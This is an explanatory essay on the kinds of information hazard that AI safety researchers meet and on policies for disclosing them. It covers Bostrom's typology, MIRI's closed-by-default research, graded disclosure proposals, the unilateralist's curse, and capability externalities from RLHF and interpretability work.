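# Kinds of information hazard met by people working on AI safety

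## What an information hazard is, and the five kinds

An information hazard is a risk of harm from the spread, or possible spread, of true information. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined the term this way in *Information Hazards* (2011) and listed about thirty varieties, with examples ranging from the genome of a lethal virus to the score of a football match that someone hoped to watch later. Most have little to do with artificial intelligence, but people who work on AI safety (the effort to keep AI systems from causing serious harm) routinely encounter a handful of them. Anyone who studies a danger closely enough to guard against it is likely to learn something about how to cause it.

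Bostrom's definition covers only true information, because he was interested in the harm that truths can do, which is less obvious than the harm done by falsehoods such as a forged test result. He also excludes commands, such as a dictator's order to invade, which cause harm but not by informing anyone. The definition is still broad, since it covers any risk of harm, whether or not harm follows. Convergence Analysis' explanatory post *What are information hazards?* (2020) gives the example of a paper on a plausibly dangerous technology. The paper created an information hazard even though the technology later proved safe. In reply to a reader, the post's author added that the definition concerns the risk of harm, not of net harm. A finding can carry a real risk and still do more good than harm, so calling it an information hazard doesn't imply that anyone should withhold it.

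People also use the term loosely. Some use it only for knowledge that harms the person who has it, such as a spoiler, although in the cases that matter most for AI the harm falls on other people. Others apply it to a whole science, but Convergence Analysis advises against calling all of biology an information hazard without a specific reason to expect harm. Whether information is a hazard also depends on whose point of view is taken. If the police might learn where a criminal is hiding, that is an information hazard for the criminal, and Bostrom comments that it is sometimes right to harm.

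### Bostrom's types

Bostrom classifies information hazards by how the information is transferred and by its effect. Three of his modes of transfer matter here. A *data hazard* comes from specific details, such as a pathogen's genetic sequence or the blueprint of a thermonuclear weapon. An *idea hazard* comes from a general idea that is dangerous even without details. The idea of making a bomb from a fission reaction may be all the guidance a well-prepared physicist needs, and merely demonstrating that a bomb works shows every other government that the effort can succeed. An *attention hazard* comes from drawing attention to a potent fact or idea, even one that anybody could already look up.

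Among the types sorted by effect, the simplest is the *enemy hazard*, in which an opponent learns something and becomes more of a threat. Bostrom's main example is military research, where spies copy a new weapon and its inventors end up having to fight against it. He argues that if secrecy can keep a country only about one generation of weapons ahead of its rivals, inventing new generations faster would not lengthen its lead. It would only bring both sides sooner to weapons that make war more destructive. A *competitiveness hazard* requires no ill will; Bostrom's example is losing a job to an applicant who knew more. The *intellectual property hazard* is the commercial case, in which one firm obtains what another firm owns.

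Finally, a *development hazard* arises when progress in a field gives people new powers with bad consequences, regardless of who is competing with whom. Bostrom's example is the physicists whose basic research, much of it done for the joy of discovery, helped make possible the atomic bomb dropped on Hiroshima. He also places advanced AI in this category. He admits that the border with enemy and competitiveness hazards is vague. The hazard is adversarial if the worry is that a rival will gain from the technology, and developmental if the worry is that the technology could cause severe accidents or be abused by almost anyone. Some technologies pose both hazards.

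### The five kinds

People working on AI safety meet five kinds of information hazard, which differ in subject and in what a careful person should do about them.

*Capability recipes* are methods or findings that would help someone build a more capable AI system sooner or more cheaply. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, describe an early and by now harmless case. A team at the University of Washington built Grover, a model that wrote fake news, to study the threat and help others defend against it. The team published the code for building the model, along with the dataset. For some months it gave the larger version's weights (the numbers a network learns in training) only to researchers who asked by email, and then it released them to everyone. The argument at the time was about disinformation, but working code for a good text generator also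 helps anyone who wants to build a better one.

*Biosecurity knowledge* is information useful for making or spreading dangerous organisms and toxins. In 2013 researchers reported what they believed was a new type of botulinum toxin that existing antitoxins did not neutralise. They asked for and got permission to publish without placing the toxin's genetic sequence in a public database, according to *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018). People working on AI safety encounter such knowledge because they need to test whether a chatbot would supply it.

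*Confidential commercial information* is what a company keeps to itself for business reasons. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, compares AI developers to drug companies, which publish their trial protocols and data on side effects but not how they synthesise the drug. An AI company might similarly withhold its training method, or the planned launch date of a model that outsiders are already testing.

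*Security details* are specifics of how someone could get past a defence. Shevlane and Dafoe give the example of a researcher who showed in 2003 how to work out the master key of a large building from one ordinary key. The researcher wrote that only replacing the whole system would fully fix the fault.

The last kind is the *attention hazard*, which can involve information that is already public. Lewis and colleagues mention that when states publicly renounced biological weapons in the Geneva protocols, Japan took this as a sign that Western powers thought such weapons useful, and started its own programme. Warnings about what AI could do may have a similar effect.

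On Bostrom's two lists the five kinds land roughly as follows.

| Kind | How the information travels | Type of effect |
|---|---|---|
| Capability recipe | Idea; data where code or weights go with it | Development; competitiveness if the worry is a rival |
| Biosecurity knowledge | Data and idea | Enemy; development where many people could misuse it |
| Confidential commercial information | Mostly data | Intellectual property and competitiveness |
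| Security details | Mostly data, sometimes an idea | Enemy |
| Attention hazard | Attention | Any of these, most often enemy or development |

The five kinds overlap. Four are defined by subject, but an attention hazard is defined by how the information spreads, so a public warning can be an attention hazard about biology, security or the prospect of powerful AI itself. Readers may also classify the same capability recipe differently, since someone who worries that any lab will build an unsafe system sees a development hazard, while someone who worries that the wrong lab will build powerful AI first sees a competitiveness hazard.

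Trade secrets are the most awkward entry. On Bostrom's definition, a leaked price list is an information hazard because it may harm the firm that owns it, yet the public may lose nothing and could even gain. Navaie treats the risk of aiding misuse and the protection of a company's competitive position as separate grounds for restricting access. That distinction is better for making decisions, because a company that calls its secrets "hazardous" makes what may be an ordinary business interest sound as serious as the danger from pathogen genomes. Bostrom's wider definition is still useful as a reminder that breaking a confidence can harm someone even when public safety is not at risk.

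A single fact can also belong to several kinds at once. An outside tester might find that an unreleased model gives sound advice on handling a pathogen when the request is phrased in a certain way. The model's abilities are the company's secret, the advice is biosecurity knowledge, the phrasing is a security detail, and the headline that a chatbot can do this would be an attention hazard. Similarly, one report of an AI safety incident could pose risks to trade secrets, public safety and cybersecurity. California's SB 53 exempts reports of critical AI safety incidents from the state's public records act and tells agencies to consider all three risks when handling them, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California enacts AI frontier model disclosure law* (2025).

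### Who handles such information

Researchers at companies and universities produce capability recipes, often as by-products of other work. Third-party evaluators, the outside organisations that test a company's systems, see unreleased models under confidentiality terms. Biosecurity specialists write the test questions and mark the answers, so they must know what a dangerously good answer looks like. Security staff know where the defences around a model are weak. Policy advisers and officials receive some of this information second-hand. Under SB 53, for example, a state office may pass incident reports to the legislature, the governor and the federal government. Communicators, who explain the risks to the public, may create an attention hazard even if they hold no secrets.

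Lewis and colleagues point out that people who generate hazardous information often would not misuse it themselves, but that their incentives favor releasing it. Life science funders increasingly require scientists to make their data public, and universities seldom grant tenure for papers that a scientist chose not to publish.

### Four questions to ask of any hazard

How much care a piece of information needs depends on four things, whichever kind it belongs to.

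**Who could misuse it?** Lewis and colleagues observe that only something like a state could act on perfect knowledge of nuclear weapons, while a single person could exploit a flaw in banking software. Shevlane and Dafoe argue that publication most helps would-be attackers in a "Goldilocks zone", who are skilled enough to apply a finding but not to make it themselves. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) distinguishes four kinds of attacker. Lone actors gain information and troubleshooting help from an AI model but still lack hands-on skill. Organised groups can pool skills and equipment. Insiders can get around identity checks and monitoring, which makes safeguards inside the model less useful against them. States start from a high level, so they gain less in relative terms, though a modest gain may matter more in their hands.

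**Would they have it anyway?** Two concepts belong here. *Counterfactual availability* is whether, and how soon, others would have had the information without the release. If a second team would have published the same thing in six months, the first team's paper gives an attacker a head start of six months and no more. *Uplift* is how much the information, or a tool such as a chatbot, raises someone's chance of succeeding at a harmful task:

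uplift = (chance of success with it) − (chance of success with what the person already had)

An uplift figure means little until one knows how many people could use the information and what each could do with success. Suppose it raises a lone amateur's chance of completing some harmful project from 1 in 1,000 to 3 in 1,000, and a state laboratory's from 60 to 66 per cent. The amateur's chance has tripled while the laboratory's has grown by only a tenth, but in percentage points the laboratory's uplift is thirty times as large, at 6 compared with 0.2. Thirty amateurs who try would add as many expected successes as the one laboratory.

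Uplift has to be measured against what people could do without the model. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a developer whose danger threshold for weapons of mass destruction depends on whether a model gives a non-expert "material uplift" beyond other publicly available research or tools. It rightly criticizes the developer for not defining how much uplift is material. To measure uplift, experimenters compare people who have the tool with people who do not. In the pilot study *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), participants attempted a complex but common laboratory procedure, some with ChatGPT o1 and the internet and others with the internet alone. The study used a real laboratory to test practical skill, since a person can learn the right answers from a chatbot and still fail at the laboratory work. For this reason,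 *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* warns against comparing uplift estimates from written tests with those from laboratory work. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift" as a main label because the word presumes an improvement that the evidence does not always support.

Researchers disagree about how far the argument that attackers "would have it anyway" excuses a release. Shevlane and Dafoe accept the argument where attackers could discover the knowledge themselves or get it from one another. They reject it where the claim is only that other scientists will soon publish the same result, or that the existing literature already contains most of it. A researcher should instead ask what decision she would want the whole field to adopt, because if every team reasons that another will publish, nobody holds back. Lewis and colleagues,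 by contrast, count information as highly risky only if it adds significantly to the harm people can do with what is already widely available. Each side seems right about a different case. Another paper on a result that anyone can already download does little new harm, apart from the attention it draws. But a prediction that rivals will publish next year is easy to make, convenient to believe and partly self-fulfilling.

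The argument can also apply to only part of a paper. *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (2026), a study of how public posts can sway what AI search tools cite, defends publishing its measurements partly by arguing that commercial firms already sell such manipulation. It still withholds its templates for generating the content.

Some information stays dangerous for longer than other information. A software flaw may lose most of its danger within weeks, once the maker has written a patch and it has been installed automatically. The master-key flaw remains dangerous for as long as the locks are in use. A launch date is worthless to a competitor after the launch. Biological information can grow more hazardous with age. For example, a published genome becomes more dangerous as the cost of synthesising DNA falls, so Lewis and colleagues advise forecasting the hazard as well as assessing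 its current level.

A company can claim the right to decide whether its own secrets are released. For a research finding, the decision often falls to whoever happens to know it, which is a poor rule. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* opens with an imagined group of scientists who have accidentally made an airborne form of HIV. Most think publication is too risky, but one disagrees and mentions it at a conference, and the details soon spread widely. The *unilateralist's curse* is this tendency for information to come out when any one of many people can release it, even if most of them think it should be withheld. Excessive secrecy is also a problem, because an author can cite a hazard to avoid scrutiny. Navaie proposes a committee for each restriction, made up of the lead researcher, a safety reviewer not involved in the study and an outside expert. The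 members sign their names to a public log entry that gives the categories of material withheld and a date for reviewing the decision. They must also write down who could misuse the material and how, or the restriction should not go ahead.

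## Three views on how much to hold back

Policies on hazardous information differ mainly in how they treat a finding by default. Under a *closed by default* policy, the finding stays private until someone clears it for release. Under an *open by default* policy, its discoverers publish it unless someone shows that it would cause a specific harm. *Graded disclosure* gives different readers different amounts of detail, depending on the hazard.

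Bostrom closes his paper with two possible responses to information hazards and doesn't choose between them. One is to take the harms of knowledge seriously and ask which areas of research to support, which to leave alone and which to impede. Scholars tend to think well of their own field, so on this view outsiders should help decide, and democratic preferences might have more influence over what scientists study. The other is to accept that some truths do harm but maintain that free inquiry is still better on balance, because attempts to steer science toward somebody's idea of the social good have dangers of their own. Bostrom also points out that people can be cautious without suppressing information, by putting less effort into looking for certain things, and he thinks that in many cases the best response is to do nothing.

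### Closed by default

In 2018, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley nonprofit that studies how to make very capable AI safe, adopted a policy of keeping most of its results internal. According to MIRI's *2018 Update* (2018), staff would have to decide explicitly to release a result, usually because they expected a specific benefit to safety.

At the time MIRI was doing what it called deconfusion, which meant forming clear concepts for problems that nobody could yet state precisely, such as what it means to aim a powerful optimising system at a chosen task. MIRI couldn't predict what else a clear concept would make possible, and it used two comparisons to explain why. Interval arithmetic calculates an upper and a lower bound on each answer. It protects the user from rounding errors but makes no computer faster, so if insights about alignment (getting AI systems to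 pursue what people intend) are like that, MIRI should spread them as widely as possible. By contrast, researchers relied heavily on probability theory in discovering machine learning, even though a programmer can now build an image classifier without thinking much about it. If alignment insights are like probability theory, publishing them might bring forward the systems that MIRI feared. Since the consequences of an insight may take five or ten years to appear, MIRI favoured delaying publication, possibly for a very long time.

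MIRI conceded that this argument weakens if AGI is close, because a new theory would then have little time to influence how people build AGI. But its staff disagreed about how close AGI was, and MIRI did not want a policy that was safe only if AGI came soon.

The other main reason was psychological. MIRI's researchers knew that their ideas might help the wrong projects, and they reported flinching from ideas whose consequences they had not yet thought through. They said they could think more freely at closed retreats, where everyone understood that nothing would be shared outside the group. The policy let them have an idea, discuss it with colleagues, and worry about its safety only when someone proposed to publish it. The evidence is the researchers' own reports, though the effect is easy to believe. It is a better argument for private discussion than for private results, since a group can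 discuss ideas privately and still publish what it finds.

MIRI also thought outsiders would lose little if it held back its early work. It compared that work to Michael Faraday's notebooks, which most scientists could safely ignore until James Clerk Maxwell turned the physics into a few equations. Explaining half-formed ideas takes time, and MIRI expected to make better decisions about release once it understood them. It could then also choose its audience, perhaps sharing a result only with other closed safety groups.

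MIRI expected substantial drawbacks from holding back its research. It would have more trouble recruiting and assessing researchers, getting outside criticism, and showing donors that its work was worth funding. Other researchers would have less time to build on results it released late, and some would waste effort rediscovering them.

Nate Soares, MIRI's executive director, wrote in *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020) that the non-public project he had been most excited about had "largely failed". The project had sought a practical foundation for alignable AI that did not depend on the training methods behind modern machine learning. Soares was unsure whether to blame the execution, the difficulty of the subject or the underlying theory. Most of MIRI's other research was also closed by default, and MIRI warned that its public work was not representative of the whole. According to MIRI's *April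 2024 Newsletter* (2024), its top priority by then was public communication and policy change, because it had grown more pessimistic about solving alignment in time and somewhat more hopeful about international agreements to halt frontier AI. In the discussion of *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser*, one employee gave the personal opinion that a research push in 2020 and 2021 had been the right bet even though it produced essentially nothing.

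The outcome is weak evidence against secrecy, because MIRI is one organisation that was attempting something very hard, and open research often fails too. It does illustrate one drawback of secrecy, since few people outside MIRI knew enough about the project to help Soares work out which of three things had gone wrong. MIRI's later turn to publicity is consistent with its earlier policy, because an organisation can warn the public about AI while keeping its technical results private.

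Some people who work on alignment are much stricter and would keep almost every idea about AI within a circle of trusted researchers. They believe that an aligned superintelligence is much harder to build than an unaligned one, and that far more people, with far more money, are working on the unaligned kind. They conclude that almost anything published will help the larger group more. They think the outcome depends on which group finishes first, so neither a benefit to alignment research nor a small overall effect is enough to justify publishing a paper. They also don't accept that an idea is safe to publish because it is already public, since a fact that a few specialists know can still become much better known.

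A simple model shows what this position needs. Suppose that things go well only if alignment research reaches some threshold before capability research reaches another, and that nobody knows where either threshold lies. A small finding that adds *a* units of alignment progress and *c* units of capability progress then improves the odds when

a / c > A / C

where *A* and *C* are what the rest of the world's research adds over the same period. If the world produces 1 unit of alignment for every 20 of capability, a paper that produces 1 for every 5 is worth publishing, even though it brings powerful AI closer. The strict view therefore needs more than the claim that alignment research helps capabilities. It has to hold that hardly any alignment paper beats the world's existing ratio, which is a demanding claim about papers written for the purpose of helping alignment. Nobody can measure these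 units, however, so the model clarifies the disagreement without settling it.

### Open by default

Arthur Kantrowitz, an American physicist, argued against secrecy on political grounds in his short essay "The Weapon of Openness". In the passage that Bostrom quotes, Kantrowitz describes a culture where access to deeper secrets brings higher status and many insiders owe most of their power to the classified material they can see. He was not surprised that such people regard publication as a danger to the country. They may be right in a given case, but outsiders cannot easily tell whether publication would endanger the country or only the insiders' power. Kantrowitz also argued that a country adopting openness unilaterally is better off even in military strength, at least in peacetime. Bostrom agrees that secrecy leads to corruption, and adds that rules restricting information have often served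 special interests.

Kantrowitz's point about motives applies well to AI companies, where the people who judge whether a method is too dangerous to publish may also profit if rivals don't learn it. His point about military strength concerns competition between states, so it has little bearing on information that a single malicious reader could use.

There is also a scientific case for openness, because other researchers can't check a claim if the evidence for it is withheld. Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims*, give the example of a developer who reports that its model refuses 94 per cent of harmful prompts. Typically the developer withholds the prompts, omits the instructions given to whoever scored the answers, and doesn't explain why 94 per cent is enough. Readers then can't tell whether the prompts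 were easy, or whether some answers scored as refusals opened with an apology and then gave the dangerous information.

They call the general pattern an "evidential inversion". In most of machine learning, the more a result matters, the more its discoverers must disclose, but claims that a leading model is safe enough to release often come with the least supporting material. They cite a 2025 index of developers' transparency, on which the average score was 40 out of 100. No major developer adequately disclosed how far its test questions overlapped with its training data, which matters because a model may have already seen the answers. They also give an example from April 2026, when Anthropic published a technical report, a risk assessment and independent evaluations with Claude Mythos Preview. They regard this as the most cooperative kind of disclosure developers currently make, yet Anthropic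 had redacted key sections of the risk report, and outsiders still could not reproduce its safety claims.

The same weakness appears in academic work. Navaie examined ten alignment papers and found none that cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its central claim. One person coded all the papers, and the sample is so small that the true share citing such a check could be as high as about 28 per cent. Nine of the ten discussed their limitations openly, but readers still have to take the researchers' word for their findings.

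Bostrom suggests that the best reason for an uncompromising commitment to openness may itself be an information hazard, which he calls a *norm hazard*. If people excuse convenient exceptions to truthful reporting, the norm may weaken for everyone. A researcher can therefore accept that publishing a particular paper would do slightly more harm than good and still publish it, because she doesn't trust herself or her colleagues to stop at one exception. This argument works best when the harm is small, and seems too weak to justify publishing a method for making a pathogen.

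The need for checking is also a limited argument for openness, since it establishes only that someone competent and independent must be able to see the evidence, not that everyone must. Navaie argues forcefully for openness, as do Vishwarupe and colleagues, and both papers then propose graded disclosure.

### Graded disclosure

Navaie's proposal is mainly about who may withhold something and how they must justify it. Material falls into one of four levels. At the first, researchers publish their code, data, test procedure and overall results. At the second, they publish the same things but remove sensitive prompts, model weights or details of attacks. At the third, they share the sensitive material only with vetted outsiders, who agree to terms of responsible disclosure. At the fourth, they announce that the material exists, explain why they are withholding it, and release it once the risk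 has fallen or someone has found a way to reduce it.

Each decision to restrict goes to the committee described earlier. A company whose technical knowledge is proprietary may use its own safety team in place of the committee's outside expert. But if the research is presented as reducing the risk of catastrophic or deceptive failures, a named external reviewer must still take part. For research that will justify a deployment or a government decision, Navaie wants a standing body that keeps minutes, like the boards that approve experiments on human subjects.

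The committee fills in and signs a form with five parts:

1. who could misuse the material, how, and on what scale;
2. how plausible that is and how much harm it would do;
3. whether redaction, aggregation or controlled access would reduce the danger;
4. which of the four levels applies;
5. the date or condition for considering wider release.

If a part is missing, the committee has a reason to refuse the restriction, so whoever wants to withhold information has to justify it. The public log entry also states the level. Anyone may object that the restriction is too broad, that the committee isn't independent enough, or that a delay has run past its review date. A new committee hears the challenge, and at least half of its members must not have been involved in the original decision.

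Vishwarupe and colleagues start from a paper's safety claims instead of its material. They want NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, to ask authors to list every claim that a highly capable model is safe enough, below a danger threshold or adequately protected. For each claim, authors would state its scope, the material needed to check it, the remaining uncertainties and the tier of disclosure they request. A test score counts only if the authors use it to support such a claim. The rule would cover models trained with more than a set amount of computation, and any paper that reports testing for certain dangerous abilities, such as help with weapons of mass destruction or autonomous hacking. The second condition would stop authors from avoiding the rule by training a small but dangerous model.

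Tier 1 is the default. Authors release enough for others to rerun the test, and may claim whatever the results support. Tier 2 is for material that is too risky to publish but can be inspected by a confidential panel or approved auditors. The public gets a summary, the reasons for each redaction and a statement of what the reviewers saw, and the claim counts as strong but qualified. Tier 3 is for material that cannot feasibly be reviewed even in confidence. Authors may still mention the finding as context, but may not use it to argue that a model is below a danger threshold or ready for release. NeurIPS would not accept an empirical paper whose main result depended on it. Reviewers check the choice of tier, and the confidential panel can decide that material submitted under Tier 2 was not sensitive enough to need it.

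The NeurIPS proposal would usefully discourage excessive secrecy, even when nobody can show that the secrecy is excessive. A developer that tests its model for help with biological weapons could keep the whole test secret, but then it couldn't cite the result as scientific proof that the model is safe. The rule would apply only to papers submitted to the conference, though, so a company could still make the same claim in a document on its own website. It also wouldn't cover a discovery that its author never means to publish. Navaie's committee could handle such a discovery, but only if the person who made it reported it.

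Other groups have applied graded disclosure within a single field. Conjecture, an AI safety start-up, wrote a policy for its own research, and biosecurity specialists have proposed tiered access to biological data.

### Why the number of people deciding matters

Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg, the philosophers who named the unilateralist's curse, showed that well-meaning people will release too much information if each acts on their own judgement. The curse can arise even when everyone is careful, because whoever is most optimistic about release effectively makes the decision, and that person has probably made a mistake.

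Suppose that ten people know something that would do more harm than good if it came out. Each has an independent 10 per cent chance of wrongly judging release to be safe, and anyone who judges it safe will release it. The chance that all ten judge correctly is 0.9 multiplied by itself ten times, or about 35 per cent. The chance of a release is therefore

1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65 per cent

although each person is right nine times out of ten. To bring the group's risk back down to 10 per cent, each member would have to cut their own chance of error to about 1 per cent.

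The result assumes that the errors are independent. If all ten people read the same mistaken paper and always reach the same verdict, they behave like one person and the risk is 10 per cent. Real groups fall somewhere in between. If the ten share a verdict half the time and judge independently the other half, the risk is about 38 per cent.

The curse works in reverse when any one person can block a release. Harmful information then comes out only if all ten people make the same mistake, which has a 1 in 10 billion chance of happening if their errors are independent. But if release would do good, and each person has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly thinking it dangerous, there is a 65 per cent chance that somebody blocks it. The table compares these rules with a vote in which at least six of the ten must favour release.

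| Rule and type of error | Chance that harmful information comes out | Chance that beneficial information stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone can release; independent errors | 65% | 1 in 10 billion |
| Anyone can block; independent errors | 1 in 10 billion | 65% |
| Six of ten must favour release; independent errors | About 1 in 6,800 | About 1 in 600 |
| Any of these rules; identical errors | 10% | 10% |

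Voting corrects errors very well when people make them independently, but not when everyone makes the same one. A committee drawn from one laboratory, whose members share the same training and employer, may provide little more protection than a single careful employee, which is a good reason for Navaie's insistence on outsiders. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg recommend that anyone deciding whether to release information talk to the others who hold it, or defer to what the group would decide. Someone who can't consult the others should demand stronger evidence before releasing it than if she alone held it.

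MIRI's policy reduces the unilateralist's curse by limiting how many people know a result and by requiring an explicit decision before anyone shares it outside the organization. A rule that let any cautious colleague veto publication would hold back too much. Committees also add a risk that the table omits, because every reviewer who reads the material could also release it.

### Where the views part

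Much of the disagreement is about how soon others would reach the same ideas on their own. MIRI's policy made most sense if its ideas were unusual and other people were unlikely to reach them soon. If three other teams are a few months behind, secrecy delays others by a few months and gives up the criticism that publication would have brought. For a particular finding, evidence of how many groups work on the problem and how long ago they had the pieces they needed can often narrow this dispute.

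The views also differ on who gains more from openness. Supporters of the strict view expect capability researchers to gain most because they have more people and money. But a rich laboratory can produce plenty of ideas itself. It lacks knowledge of which ones work, and an untested suggestion doesn't supply that. A small alignment group, though, may have few colleagues beyond those it reaches by publishing. The strict view therefore seems much stronger for a tested method that saves a laboratory months of experiments than for a speculative essay.

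Holding back may also fail to keep an idea secret. Bostrom warns that clumsy suppression often backfires, since an adversary who notices the attempt may infer that the idea is valuable. In 1979 the US government tried to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from printing Howard Morland's account of how a hydrogen bomb works. Its case weakened when some of the supposed secrets turned out to be in a published encyclopedia already, and readers took the attempted censorship as a sign that Morland was at least partly right. Navaie's public log has a similar problem, because anyone who reads it learns that a secret exists and roughly what kind of secret it is. Navaie thinks a log can make a decision accountable without defeating the restriction, and that is probably true for most AI research. But if a capable reader could reconstruct a dangerous idea from a hint, even publishing its category may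 reveal too much.

The hardest disagreement is over whether to trust the people who decide. Under MIRI's policy, discoverers judge their own work. Kantrowitz would have disliked this, though a nonprofit that expects secrecy to cost it donations has less to gain from it than a company guarding a product. A group that wrongly withholds a result can still publish it later, but it can't take back one it wrongly released. This justifies delay when the possible harm is severe and the doubt is genuine. But a company protecting its market position can make the same argument, so outside reviewers and fixed review dates matter most when those keeping the secret have the most to gain from it.

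## Capability recipes: whether safety research helps build stronger AI

Safety researchers seldom set out to make AI more capable, but their work can still produce a capability recipe. A training method that gets a model to do what people want also makes the model more useful, and therefore easier to sell. Interpretability research, which studies how trained networks work internally, may show designers why one architecture beats another. Developers may also take a test devised to explain a behaviour and use it as a target for the next model. This unintended help is called a *capabilities externality*. People in the field have argued most about training on human feedback and interpretability.

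### Training on human feedback

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare a model's answers and pick the ones they prefer. Developers train a second model to predict these choices, then adjust the first model until its answers score well with the second. OpenAI used RLHF to build ChatGPT, which it released in November 2022.

Paul Christiano worked on RLHF at OpenAI between 2017 and 2020. He saw it as a first step toward harder techniques, in which people would use AI assistants to judge work they couldn't evaluate alone. After ChatGPT became popular, critics argued that this research had made AI more profitable and so sped up the development of the dangerous systems it was supposed to guard against. Christiano defended the work in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023).

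Christiano thought that developers would have adopted RLHF sooner or later, and that training a model simply to imitate good answers worked nearly as well. He expected safety researchers to account for only a small part of AI progress, because they are few and mostly aren't trying to speed it up. He also doubted that holding back would gain much time. If AI systems stay clumsy, people underestimate them for longer, and progress then comes faster and more abruptly once they notice. Researchers would also have lost the chance to see which problems remain after the simple fix. His "wild" guess was that his work on RLHF and early language models had brought powerful AI closer by a few days.

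One critic, commenting below the post, thought the harm was much greater. The critic estimated that ChatGPT did as much for capability research as $10 billion of new investment, by raising OpenAI's value and setting off a race between Google and Microsoft. Christiano called the figure unreasonable until he learned that the critic was counting all spending on AI, which the critic put at $200–500 billion for 2023. He was happy to accept an effect of 2 to 5 per cent of that total. They still disagreed about how much sooner AGI would arrive because of ChatGPT's release. Christiano thought 1 to 4 weeks, while the critic thought 8 to 16, partly because the critic expected the money ChatGPT attracted to go more directly toward AGI than most AI spending does.

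Those figures are for ChatGPT as a whole. The critic credited RLHF with at least half of ChatGPT's impact, which makes RLHF's share at least 4 to 8 weeks. Christiano thought ChatGPT would have done about as well if OpenAI had instead trained it on examples of good dialogue, so his figure for RLHF must be far smaller. The critic later pointed to Sydney, the erratic chatbot that Microsoft attached to its Bing search engine in early 2023, as an example of what a company gets without RLHF. This example relied on an outsider's guess about how Microsoft had trained Sydney, and it is good evidence for the critic's side only if that guess was right.

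Even the critic's estimate is a matter of months, and whether months matter depends on what people would have done with them. Christiano argued that so little work on reducing AI risk was being done in 2018 that losing a week of it did little harm. This seems reasonable for 2018, but it also implies that a recipe published today does more harm than the same recipe did then, since many more people now work on reducing the risk. Christiano thought the most serious charge against safety-minded researchers was that they helped train large language models at all.

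### An interpretability result that designers used

The best-documented case of a capabilities externality began with *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022), an interpretability paper from Anthropic. An induction head is part of a small circuit that copies and completes patterns. If a text has already mentioned Harry Potter, the circuit makes the model more likely to predict "Potter" the next time "Harry" appears. The researchers argued that such circuits play a major role in large models' ability to learn a task from the text they are given.

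These circuits depend on attention. Transformers, the standard architecture for language models, use attention to compare each token (a word or piece of a word) with the others. Doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the computation this takes. State-space models need less computation because they carry forward a running summary of fixed size, but in 2022 they were worse at language. In *Hungry Hungry Hippos*, Fu, Dao and colleagues (2022) used two small tests to find out why. In the induction test, the model has to recall which symbol followed a special marker earlier in the sequence. In the recall test, it is given pairs such as *a 2, c 4, b 3* and must answer *2* when *a* appears again.

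Existing state-space models did badly on both tests. Fu and colleagues concluded that these models couldn't reliably remember what came after a particular token or compare tokens across a sequence, and they designed a new layer, H3, to do both. One component of H3 remembers the most recent tokens, and another holds a token for the rest of the sequence. Multiplying their signals lets H3 store the *2* only if the token before it was *a*, and output it only when *a* reappears.

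The table gives their results, with perplexity measured on small models of about 125 million parameters. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better.

| Design | Induction test | Recall test | Perplexity | Perplexity with two attention layers added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S4D (state-space) | 35.6% | 86.0% | 24.9 | – |
| Gated State Spaces | 6.8% | 78.0% | 24.0 | 19.8 |
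| H3 | 100% | 99.8% | 21.0 | 19.6 |
| Transformer | 100% | 100% | 20.6 | – |

Without attention layers, H3 beat Gated State Spaces by 3 points. When each design had two ordinary attention layers, the lead shrank to 0.2 points and both beat the transformer. Other researchers could therefore get most of the benefit that Fu and colleagues got from the interpretability result by keeping a small amount of attention in their models.

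Other designers soon took up the tests. *Hyena Hierarchy* (Poli, Massaroli and colleagues, 2023) used a larger set of such tasks to help generalise H3, and reported matching a transformer of 335 million parameters with 20 per cent less computation. *Mamba* (2023), which introduced another state-space design, reported that a small Mamba model trained on induction sequences of 256 tokens perfectly handled sequences of up to about a million. Mamba's main advance was a mechanism for selecting what to remember. When its designers put that mechanism inside H3's architecture, accuracy on a related copying test rose from 57 to 99.7 per cent. By 2025, recall tests had become a popular and inexpensive way to assess new architectures, according to *Revisiting associative recall in modern recurrent models* (2025).

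At first, this seemed unlikely to matter much. *Interpretability Externalities Case Study*, a forum post about H3, called it unlikely that this type of architecture would become the state of the art. In the discussion of the post, the AI safety researcher Lawrence Chan added that he knew of no real capability advance that had come from interpretability, least of all one that still worked at larger scale.

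The prediction about architecture has not held up well, at least for models that mix the two approaches. *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025) describes how the chip maker NVIDIA builds its open models mainly from Mamba-2 layers and expert layers (which use only part of the network for each token), with a few attention layers. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) introduces a version with 550 billion parameters, which NVIDIA claims generates text five times as fast as other leading open models, with similar accuracy. According to *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), the rival open Qwen models are also hybrids. Tri Dao, one of H3's two lead authors, also worked on Hyena and co-wrote Mamba-2.

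The case shows that capability researchers read interpretability papers and can build on them within a year, since the induction-heads paper and H3 both came out in 2022. But the induction-heads paper may not have brought these architectures forward by much. Fu and colleagues already had state-space models, a known performance gap to explain, and the idea of multiplying signals, which they took from earlier work on more efficient attention. They also cited separate work for the recall test. The interpretability paper gave them a reason to think that these particular skills mattered, but another team studying the same gap would probably have tested memory before long, so the paper seems more likely to have saved months than years. Mamba is even weaker evidence of a speedup, because testing a design on the induction task doesn't show that the design came from it.

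### Whether to publish interpretability research

Concern on Twitter about H3 helped prompt Chan and Marius Hobbhahn, another safety researcher, to write in 2023 about whether to publish research in mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer the algorithms inside a network. They thought there was no general answer. A finding might improve a network directly, though they knew of no case where an attempt to make a network more interpretable had also made it more capable. It might also inspire a designer, as happened with H3, or give developers tools to see sooner whether a change to a model has worked.

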